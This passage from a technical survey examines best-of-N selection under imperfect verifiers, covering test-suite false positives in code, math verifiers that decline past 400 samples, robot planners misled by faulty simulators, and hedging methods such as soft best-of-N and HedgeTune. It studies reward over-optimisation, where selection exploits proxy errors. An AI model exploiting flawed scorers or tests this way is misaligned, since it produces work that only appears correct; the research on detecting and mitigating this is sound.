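A reward model gives each answer a score, whereas a test suite usually just passes or fails it. With pass/fail checks, accuracy on a given prompt rises towards a ceiling as N grows and then levels off, because false positives (wrong answers that pass) make up a fixed share of all the answers that pass. That ceiling can be lower than the accuracy of greedy decoding, and if wrong answers are penalised, extra samples can do harm. Verifiers for mathematics and robots mostly give graded scores, so quality can fall as N grows, as it does with reward models.

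### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose a sample is right with probability p. The check accepts a right answer with probability τ (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false positive rate). A sample is then both right and accepted with probability τp, and the chance that it passes at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p).

If the system returns the first answer that passes, or a random one of those that pass, that answer is right with probability τp/s, however many samples it took to find. Drawing more samples only raises the chance that something passes, which is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Counting an empty result as a failure, the accuracy is

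accuracy = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to pools that mix several models. The first factor, τp/s, is the ceiling.

Song and colleagues report that 31.8% of Llama-3-8B's samples on HumanEval are right, while greedy decoding scores 58.5%. If the tests accept every right program and 10% of wrong ones, a sample passes with probability 0.318 + 0.1 × 0.682 = 0.386, so the ceiling on accuracy is 0.318/0.386 = 82.3%. The table gives the result for other false positive rates, treating all problems as equally hard.

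| Wrong programs that pass | Ceiling | Samples needed to beat greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.9% | 3 |
| 10% | 82.3% | 3 |
| 25% | 65.1% | 4 |
| 40% | 53.8% | Never |

When the false positive rate is above the break-even point of 33%, selection is less accurate than greedy decoding at every N. The ceiling is still higher than the accuracy of a random sample whenever τ is greater than f, so even a slightly informative check is better than choosing at random when N is large.

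A graded score doesn't give this assurance. In Iyengar's version of the formula for graded scores, accuracy at large N approaches the share of right answers among those at the very top of the score range, rather than among all answers that pass. In the earlier example, where 1% of samples are wrong but outscore all the others, that share is zero.

False positives have little effect when N is small. Iyengar shows that they lower accuracy by at most N × f, where f is the fraction of wrong answers that pass the check. If f is 1%, best-of-5 is at most five percentage points less accurate than it would be with a check that passes no wrong answers.

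### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws". HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, each have an extended version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task at temperature 0.8. They used the original tests as the check and counted a passing program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests.

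One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounds each number down to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, a passing program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would let them match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

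Iyengar reports that false positive rates rise with a model's ability, which seems to contradict the other study, but the two studies measure different rates. Iyengar's is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the other is the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes subtler mistakes, so each of its wrong programs is more likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them. If a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, 19% of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 80% of the time, the share is only 6%, even if 25% of its wrong programs pass.

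### When a wrong answer carries a cost

A wrong program and no program count equally against accuracy, but a hidden bug can do more damage than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for a correct program, deducted up to eight points for a wrong one, and gave zero if no program passed the tests. The system returned the first program that passed, within a limit of up to 200 attempts. With a four-point deduction, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the deduction was large enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

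Later successes are less trustworthy, even though each attempt is independent. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain after many failures are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. On the easy 58% of tasks, 87% of samples are right, and on the hard 42%, only 13% are. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A passing program is therefore right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones, and more attempts can't raise accuracy above these ceilings. The table is calculated from these values.

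| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Nothing passes | Value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

Accuracy never falls, but going from two attempts to an unlimited number adds 7 points of right answers and 11 points of wrong ones.

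With unlimited attempts, the system always returns an answer, as greedy decoding does, so the more accurate of the two is better regardless of how heavily wrong answers are penalised. To be the better choice, greedy decoding would have to be right on more than 71.6% of tasks, almost 16 points above the average sample. Song and colleagues measured a larger gap for Llama-3-8B at temperature 1, though the gap is probably smaller at temperature 0.8.

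A high failure rate can be a warning that the answers that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing answer is wrong as f(1 − p)/s, where f is the share of wrong answers that pass, p is the share of samples that are right, and s is the share of samples that pass. This is one minus the ceiling. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If half of all samples pass, a passing answer is wrong 2% of the time. If only one in 20 passes, it is wrong 39% of the time.

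Stroebl and colleagues studied only short programming tasks with human-written tests, and they excluded tasks whose original tests rejected programs that passed the extended tests. Tests written by a language model would also reject some correct programs.

### More tests and more judges

Adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11% on a sample of programming problems. In the Llama-3-8B example, that reduction would raise the ceiling from 85% to 96%.

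The gain from adding tests depends on the new tests catching different mistakes. In experiments from *Verification Trap* (2026), a language model wrote tests from task descriptions that contained a false premise. With 64 candidate programs per task, adding tests did not systematically reduce the rate of wrong selections, because the extra tests were based on the same false premise.

The same difficulty arises when several language models judge an answer. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling on accuracy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

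Suppose 30% of samples are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. One in five wrong answers is plausible enough to fool each judge 70% of the time, and the rest never do. With one judge, the ceiling is 73%. A majority vote of very many judges accepts every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, so the ceiling drops to 68%. In Iyengar's data, the vote lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

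### A mathematics verifier that peaked at 400 samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported the decline with graded verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They introduced GSM8K and trained versions of GPT-3 to score solutions to its problems. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions and trained the verifier to predict whether each one's final answer was correct. The labels ignored the reasoning, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as right.

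With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem and then began to decline. Cobbe and colleagues, who tested up to 3,200 samples, suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". On the curve that Gao and colleagues later fitted to reward models, if the peak were at 400 samples, only about 4% of the peak gain would be lost by 3,200. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer raised accuracy further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

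This is one of the few studies that use greedy decoding as the baseline, but its greedy answers came from a model trained for 20 passes over the data, while its samples came from one trained for only two. With few training problems, the verifier's pick from 100 samples was no better than the greedy answer. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than greedy decoding from a model almost 30 times its size.

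### Choosing a robot's next movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *RoboMonkey* (2025) applies best-of-N to such models, using a learned verifier to score the candidate actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the verifier is wrong. They used a simulator as the verifier so that they could control its errors.

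They kept the robot's model, π0.5, fixed and tested it on 20 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, running each of the 60 cases ten times. At every decision, the model generated between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. The verifier simulated each sequence for five control steps and scored it half on safety and half on progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again, for up to 200 steps.

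The researchers put one of three errors into the verifier's simulation: random noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The robot acted in an unaltered simulation. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
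|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Average of the three errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selecting with a faulty verifier was no worse than taking one random sample. It achieved about half of the improvement in safe completion that a perfect verifier gives, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

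Quality did fall with N in some cases, which Khattar and colleagues selected afterwards because they show the effect.

| Case | Verifier's error | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation | Episodes per N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Hardest tasks near people | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
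| Easiest obstacle tasks | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |

In the soda can case, successes fell from five to one. If the true success rate were the same at both values of N, a gap that large would still appear about one time in seven, so some are almost certain to appear by chance among 60 cases. The result for tasks near people is firmer, because safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, when each case was repeated 18 times instead of ten. The decline on the obstacle tasks became weaker with the extra repetitions.

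In the last two rows, the proxy reward of the selected actions also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so these cases don't match the usual definition of over-optimisation. The frying-pan placement task with position noise fits better. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the score of the same actions in the unaltered simulation fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, although its success rate reached 100% with a perfect verifier.

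All the declines in the table are measured from N = 5 or N = 30, so they show a loss relative to a better N, not relative to a single random sample. Khattar and colleagues did not test a deterministic action, the counterpart of greedy decoding. They also worked entirely in simulation, with errors that they injected, and a real robot's verifier may fail in other ways.

### Unsafe actions that look safe

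A system can select an unsafe action for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation but give the action a progress score high enough to outweigh it, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. Or the verifier may fail to predict the violation, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice.

An obvious guard against the first case is to discard every candidate with a predicted violation and choose the remaining one with the best progress score. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions from the 40 easier cases under position noise, using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 candidates. The number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of the increase may come from the 268 decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the five-candidate count excludes them.

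The filter can't remove missed unsafe choices, the false positives of the safety check, because they have no predicted violation. A larger pool contains more of them. With the two errors in the arm's response, missed unsafe choices under the ordinary weighted score also rose as N grew from 5 to 75, from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong one. The filter would have chosen the same actions in those cases, because a weighted-score winner with no predicted violation must already have the best progress score among all candidates that look safe.

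The same limit holds for any filter built only on the verifier's predictions. When the verifier makes identical predictions for a harmful action and a harmless one, such a filter must keep both or discard both. A stricter rule, such as requiring more distance from obstacles, might catch some harmful actions, but it would also reject safe ones with the same predictions.

### Softer selection and new weights

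Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at N = 75. The first was soft best-of-N, which draws a candidate at random but favours high scores. The table compares it with ordinary best-of-N. They tried four settings of soft best-of-N, and the table shows the one they highlight for each error.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
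| Arm too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so differences of three or four points could partly be chance, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes the gains look larger. Still, with two of the faulty verifiers, soft selection completed more tasks safely than ordinary best-of-N did with a perfect verifier (49.8%), possibly because even the perfect verifier looks only five steps ahead, so the action it scores highest is not always best for the whole task.

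The second remedy was to recalculate the weights of the safety and progress scores so that the less reliable score counted for less. On the hardest tasks near people, safe completion then rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75, instead of falling from 82% to 70%. Not all cases improved. Compared with soft selection using the original weights, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% for the strong arm but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% for the weak one. Under position noise, the procedure set the safety score's weight to zero, and safe completion rose slightly, but so did violations.

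### A learned robot score that loses to a single action

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives the clearest robot result with a learned score. A simulated arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate, guided by a policy that imitated ten scripted demonstrations. Best-of-N chose among copies of the policy's action with random noise added, using a verifier trained on 500 synthetic comparisons between actions. The study also reports both simpler baselines. One noisy action corresponds to a random sample, and the policy's action without noise corresponds to the greedy output. The figures are total rewards per episode.

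| | Drawer | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| Action without noise | 898 | 1,111 |
| One noisy action | 755 | 878 |
| Best-of-16 with the learned verifier | 530 | 375 |
| Selection by a perfect verifier | 898 | 1,111 |

Best-of-16 earned 30% less reward than a random sample on the drawer task and 57% less on the plate task, where selection was already harmful at N = 4. A verifier trained on 2,000 comparisons beat a single noisy action at every N. But even the perfect verifier only matched the action without noise, so in this set-up selection had little advantage over using the deterministic output.

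Bakshi and Bose mainly test a planner that scores 256 noisy plans and averages them, giving high-scored plans more weight. At its sharpest setting, this is close to best-of-256. For a drawer-opening task, an author compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which had the higher reward. The scorer trained on these judgements agreed with 97% of held-out ones, the best result of any scorer in the study. Yet the planner using this scorer at the sharpest setting never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the policy alone opened it in all 10 of its runs.

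The author could not tell the two clips apart in 55 of the pairs, and the planner apparently needed those close comparisons. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. When they removed the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest correctly, the drawer never opened. High accuracy on easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can choose among similar candidates. Another scorer, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with true reward across the planner's own candidates.

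Bakshi and Bose's safest remedy uses 100 ranked pairs of these candidates to estimate how far to trust the scorer, and stops selecting if the estimate is zero or negative. With 500 synthetic comparisons, it earned 94% of the reward the policy earned alone on the drawer task and 86% on the plate task, far more than sharp selection did. Collecting half of the 500 comparisons from the planner's own attempts raised sharp selection's reward on the drawer task from 504 to 834.

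These experiments used small networks in simulation, usually with ten runs per setting, and the human judgements on the arm tasks came from the two authors. Selection did not always cause losses. On a task that involved opening a window, it raised the reward from 295 to at least 375, regardless of how many comparisons the scorer had learned from.

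## Does weaker selection prevent the loss?

Weaker selection can prevent most of the loss from drawing too many samples if developers can measure true quality on some outputs in advance, but it doesn't guarantee a result as good as greedy decoding. At their weakest setting, most of these methods return a random sample rather than the greedy output, so if the greedy output is better than best-of-N with the best N, tuning N won't match it.

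All the methods in this section keep the existing scorer and change how closely selection follows it. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging.

### Choosing a smaller N

To tune N, a developer needs held-out prompts and, for each prompt, a pool of outputs whose true quality is known. The developer can use one large pool to estimate the results for every smaller pool size by averaging over all its subsets of that size. For example, a developer could do this with the earlier pool of four answers about prime numbers, which had proxy rewards of 0.88 (wrong), 0.80 (right), 0.71 (right) and 0.35 (wrong).

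| N | Subsets | Subsets in which the highest-scored answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% |

Three of the six pairs contain the overrated answer, and selecting from any of the other three gives a correct one. In a real test, you would average these figures over many prompts and choose the N with the highest average.

Quality can peak at a small N. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which quality fell above N = 16. The reward model's training data had 25% label noise, about as much as real human judgements contain. In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests, quality fell above N = 32 when the reward model had little training data.

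A smaller pool is also less likely to contain a good answer, so a developer who reduces N to avoid overrated answers gives up some of the potential gain from selection.

### Soft best-of-N

A method from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) separates the size of the pool from the strength of selection. Soft best-of-N draws N samples as usual, then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of returning candidate i, with proxy reward rᵢ, is

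P(i) = exp(β × rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × rⱼ),

where the sum covers all N candidates. This formula is known as a softmax. The setting β is an inverse temperature, 1/T, which works like the temperature used for sampling tokens but applies to scores. The table shows the probabilities for the same four answers at two temperatures.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Correct? | T = 0.4 (β = 2.5) | T = 0.05 (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
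| 9 | 0.88 | No | 36.5% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 0.80 | Yes | 29.9% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 0.71 | Yes | 23.9% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 0.35 | No | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The chance of a right answer is 54% at the higher temperature, which is the best any temperature does on this pool, and 19% at the lower one. A random choice is right 50% of the time, and ordinary best-of-4 is never right. The overrated answer is always the most likely to be chosen, and a higher temperature only reduces the gap between it and the others. If greedy decoding gets this question right, soft selection still gives a wrong answer nearly half the time, even at the best temperature.

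Very large values of β turn the rule into best-of-N, and β = 0 gives a random sample. A negative β favours low scores, and the rule approaches worst-of-N as β becomes more negative. The notation varies between papers. The original paper uses a λ that gives hard selection near zero, while Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse of that quantity.

The softmax depends only on β times the differences between scores in the same pool, so doubling the spread of the scores has the same effect as doubling β. With raw scores, the same β can therefore give strong selection on one prompt and weak selection on another. Converting scores to ranks removes this variation.

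Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a limit on how far soft selection moves the output. If scores run from 0 to 1,

KL divergence ≤ log( N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−β)) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the largest factor by which the rule can raise any answer's probability. With β = 2, this factor is 5.3 at N = 16 and never exceeds 7.4 for any N. Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to N.

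Soft selection gives some protection in the worst case. Suppose one random sample in 1,000 is dangerous and the scorer overrates all such samples. Best-of-64 then returns one about 6% of the time, while soft selection with β = 2 does so at most 0.74% of the time for any N. This limit applies only to how often dangerous answers appear, not to how harmful they are. It also applies to rare good answers, so a developer can't get both strong protection and a large gain from rare answers.

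Aminian and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that smoothing helps most when the proxy reward is poor. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, soft selection also generally did better than hard selection at N = 75 when the verifier was faulty.

### Drawing the number of samples at random

Khalaf and colleagues propose a third rule, best-of-Poisson. For each prompt, the program draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many samples and returns the one with the highest score. With μ = 3, it uses four samples on average, but it uses one sample 5% of the time and seven or more 8% of the time.

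Choosing the number of samples at random allows finer control. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 raises the winner's average rank on the proxy from the 50th percentile to the 67th, with no setting in between, whereas μ can take any value. Best-of-Poisson also has only one parameter, μ, while soft best-of-N has two, N and β.

If scores are ranks and the pool is unlimited, soft best-of-N returns answers with exactly the same probabilities as best-of-N with N drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean β, redrawing any zeros. This follows from writing exp(βu) as the series 1 + βu + (βu)²/2 + …, where each power of the rank u corresponds to one value of N. Best-of-Poisson adds one to the draw instead of redrawing zeros, so its probabilities differ slightly. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for the same average rank on the proxy, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than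 that of soft best-of-N.

Under either rule, average true quality is therefore a weighted average of best-of-N's average true quality at different values of N, so it can't exceed best-of-N's peak. To see how close the rules come to that limit, suppose that an output's true quality equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless.

| Rule | Average true quality | Share of returned outputs that are worthless |
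|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.49 | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.51 | 47% |
| Best-of-256 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 2, unlimited pool | 0.63 | 2% |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 10.5, unlimited pool | 0.81 | 10% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 10.4 samples on average | 0.81 | 10% |

Each rule reaches about 0.81 at its best setting, so a developer who can choose N freely gains nothing on average from the softer rules here. They are more useful to someone who has already fixed a large N or wants a setting between two whole-number values of N.

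As the last column shows, the setting with the highest average quality gives a user a worthless output ten times as often as a random sample does. Someone more concerned about the worst case might prefer β = 2, which gives up much of the average gain to keep worthless outputs rare. If greedy decoding reliably gave outputs with a quality of 0.85, it would have a higher average quality and fewer worthless outputs than every row in the table.

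### How HedgeTune finds the setting

HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues designed to tune all three rules, replaces trial and error with an equation. For best-of-N it works as follows.

1. Collect a set of outputs, and give each a proxy reward and a true score. The true score could come from an answer key, a stronger reward model or a language-model judge.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank u, the share of outputs that score lower, and pair it with the output's true score r(u).
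3. For a trial value of N, estimate how much the average true score would change if selection became slightly stronger.
4. Adjust N until this change is zero, then round to a whole number.

The condition in the last step is

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + N × ln u is negative at low ranks and positive above u = e^(−1/N). At N = 10 it changes sign at u = 0.905, so a slightly larger N makes outputs in the top 9.5% more likely to win and all others less likely. Raising N helps as long as that top group is better on average than the rest, with each output weighted by how much its probability of winning changes. In the example with a worthless top 1%, the equation gives an optimum of N = 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 are equally good.

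In soft best-of-N, stronger selection stops improving outputs when the average covariance between rank and true quality is zero. This covariance is calculated within each pool, with candidates weighted by their chance of selection, and then averaged over many simulated pools.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on an artificial problem where the right setting is known. It found that setting for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, but soft best-of-N was harder to tune because standard estimates were numerically unstable.

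The equation also holds at a minimum, so if quality first falls and then rises with N, the solution is the worst setting. Khalaf and colleagues saw some curves of this kind with trained reward models. A careful developer would therefore compare quality at the solution with quality at N = 1 and at the largest practical N.

### Tests on one prompt and on 800

Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging on a single prompt, a Reddit post. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of the post at temperature 1. A reward model trained for summaries scored each one, and the researchers treated these scores as the true quality.

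They then built a faulty proxy that equalled the true score for most summaries but reversed the order of the top 5%, so that better summaries in that group got lower proxy rewards. They also tried this with the top 10%, 15% and 20%. They ran best-of-N with up to 1,000 samples and best-of-Poisson with an average of up to 51. With both methods, true quality rose and then fell, as usual.

With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N at its best temperature achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N when N was about 50 or more. True reward here is the share of cases in which the chosen summary's true score exceeds a random summary's by at least 10%.

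Both rules in this comparison drew the same number of samples, so the gain measures how much soft selection helps someone who has already chosen a large N. It doesn't show that soft selection beats best-of-N at the N where best-of-N performs best.

Their second experiment used proxy errors that arose from training. It followed Coste and colleagues' set-up, with 12,600 answers to each prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, adding 25% label noise for half of the proxies, and repeated every training run four times. They scored all the answers to 800 prompts, about ten million in total.

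The outcome depended on the proxy. Over-optimisation was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data. In those cases, a well-chosen temperature let soft best-of-N reach the peak quality of best-of-N and then stay almost level as N grew. With some proxies, true quality fell from the second sample onwards, and the best setting was N = 1 or β = 0. Hedging then avoids the loss by ignoring the proxy and returning a random sample.

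Neither experiment includes a greedy baseline. Both report averages, so they don't show how bad the worst selected outputs were. Khalaf and colleagues also report, in conference slides, that hedging helped on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks with known answers, using reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### True scores, and one setting for every prompt

The main obstacle to calibration is that it needs true scores, which are scarce in the situations where people rely on a proxy. Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune as a one-time calibration on a small set of paired proxy and true scores, which is realistic if an answer key or an expensive judge is available.

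The number of labelled outputs needed depends on N. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1.6% of ranks 63% of the time. A developer with 1,000 labelled outputs has only 16 in that range, so a few unusual ones could change the estimate considerably. Labelling more of the highest-scored outputs would help more than labelling outputs at random, provided the calculation accounts for the uneven sampling.

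The calibrated setting then applies to every prompt, although the best N can differ widely between prompts, as in the earlier two-prompt example. Tuning the setting for each prompt would require true scores for that prompt's outputs, and a developer who had those could return the best output directly. The calibration may also fail if users start asking different kinds of questions, or if the developer changes the language model or the scorer.

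### Favouring candidates that resemble the others

Jinnai and colleagues' method can respond to each prompt without new true scores, because it uses information from the pool itself. It builds on minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares every candidate with all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. Their rule, MBR-BoN, adds this average to the proxy reward and returns the candidate with the highest value of

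proxy reward + β × average similarity to the pool.

Here β sets the weight of similarity, so β = 0 gives ordinary best-of-N and a very large β gives minimum Bayes risk decoding. (In soft best-of-N, by contrast, a larger β means stronger selection by the proxy.)

In the prime-number pool, let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same number and 0 otherwise. Each answer of 8 matches itself and one other, for an average of 0.5, while the answers of 9 and 7 match only themselves and average 0.25. With β = 0.5, the overrated answer scores 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.005, and the correct answer with a full list scores 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. The rule therefore returns the correct answer, while soft selection returns a correct answer only about half the time.

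The similarity term works here because the samples' errors differ. If most samples share a mistake, the term favours that mistake. It also penalises a right answer that only one sample reaches, which is often the answer developers draw many samples to find.

For free text, Jinnai and colleagues measured similarity with a model that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The prompts were 805 general instructions from AlpacaFarm and two sets of 1,000 from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two language models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote up to 128 answers per prompt. The researchers used three reward models as proxies and a more accurate one, Eurus, as the gold model.

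MBR-BoN had a higher average gold score than both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. The rank correlation between the proxies and the gold model was only 0.32 to 0.40, which left room for improvement. The advantage disappeared in a further test where the proxy agreed more closely with the gold model, with a correlation of 0.66.

Tuning β still requires true scores. Jinnai and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for this, but found afterwards that ten would have been enough to beat best-of-N. The best values of β ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because the reward models use different scales. For one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the chosen value was 20 on every dataset. That was the highest they tried, so a larger value might have done better.

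Comparing the answers adds little computation at this scale. Generating 128 answers took 134 seconds on an older graphics card, and comparing them took two. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so the extra computation matters more for pools of thousands.

They also tried rewarding candidates for their probability under the language model instead of their similarity to the rest of the pool. This was only marginally better than best-of-N. Probability is a poor measure of how typical an answer is, because answers with the same meaning but different wording can have very different probabilities.

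The similarity term steers selection away from unusual outputs, so it may make freak errors less common. But Jinnai and colleagues evaluated it by average gold score and did not compare it with greedy decoding.

### Weighting the model's own probabilities

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do make that comparison. Their method gives separate weights to the language model and the scorer. The target probability of an answer y is proportional to

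π(y)^α × exp(β × r(y)),

where π(y) is the model's own probability for the answer and r(y) its proxy reward. With α = 1, this is the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches as the pool grows. A larger α favours answers the model considers probable, and as α grows without limit, only the most probable answer remains. The weight β can be negative, which reverses the scorer's ranking.

The researchers set the weights α and β by sampling answers to a few hundred questions with known solutions, then adjusting the weights step by step to raise the expected true score.

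The experiment tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. The model's output was limited to a single letter. The proxy was artificial so that its accuracy could be set. The experiment used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. Without a scorer, random sampling was right 63.4% of the time and greedy decoding 66.1%.

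One version kept α at 1 and did not allow β to be negative. Wang and colleagues consider this version essentially the same as HedgeTune. When the proxy was right 40% of the time or less, calibration set β to zero. It was correct to ignore such a useless proxy, but this version then gave the same results as random sampling, 2.7 points below greedy decoding.

When α is not fixed, the method can instead give more weight to the model's own probabilities and move towards the greedy answer. Allowing negative β helped further when the proxy was less accurate than guessing, because the answers it scored highly were then probably wrong. Allowing negative β would be risky with a real scorer, whose errors may follow a different pattern on new questions.

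When the answer is a single letter, the greedy output is also the most probable answer. For longer answers the two can differ, and the pool of samples the method selects from may contain neither.

#### Pooling several scorers

The same formula works with more than two sources, with a separate weight for each source's score. Wang and colleagues call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The gain from adding a source depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the others.

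Suppose each scorer alone can tell a right answer from a wrong one 69% of the time. Under Wang and colleagues' model, in which the scores follow bell curves, four scorers with independent errors together reach 84%. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reach only 74%, and even an unlimited number can't exceed 76%.

Their test on GSM8K combined the ratings of four small language models instead of reward models. One model wrote up to 200 answers per question, and all four rated each answer by how probable its tokens were. The table shows average accuracy over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The third column shows the accuracy of the best of several ordinary best-of-N rules, which used either one model's ratings or the unweighted sum.

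| Model that wrote the answers | One random sample | Most accurate best-of-N | SLOP, highest-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights improved on the best ordinary rule by one to three points for the three weaker models and made no real difference for the strongest. Wang and colleagues also tried calculating the weights directly from the averages and correlations of the scores. The calculated weights sometimes worked nearly as well, but with Gemma-3-1B one version of the calculation was no better than a random sample.

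Much of the improvement for the weaker models probably comes from Phi-3.5-mini, which had by far the largest weight in two of those three pools. A single random answer from Phi-3.5-mini is right more often than the answer selected from any of the other three models' pools, so a developer who can run it as a scorer would do better to have it answer the question instead.

This test has no greedy baseline. For the three weaker models, selection gains 13 to 22 points over a random sample, which is more than greedy decoding's 11.5-point lead for Qwen2-7B on GSM8K at temperature 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, selection gains only about three points, which a modest advantage for greedy decoding would cancel.

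## Does marking down uncertain samples prevent the loss?

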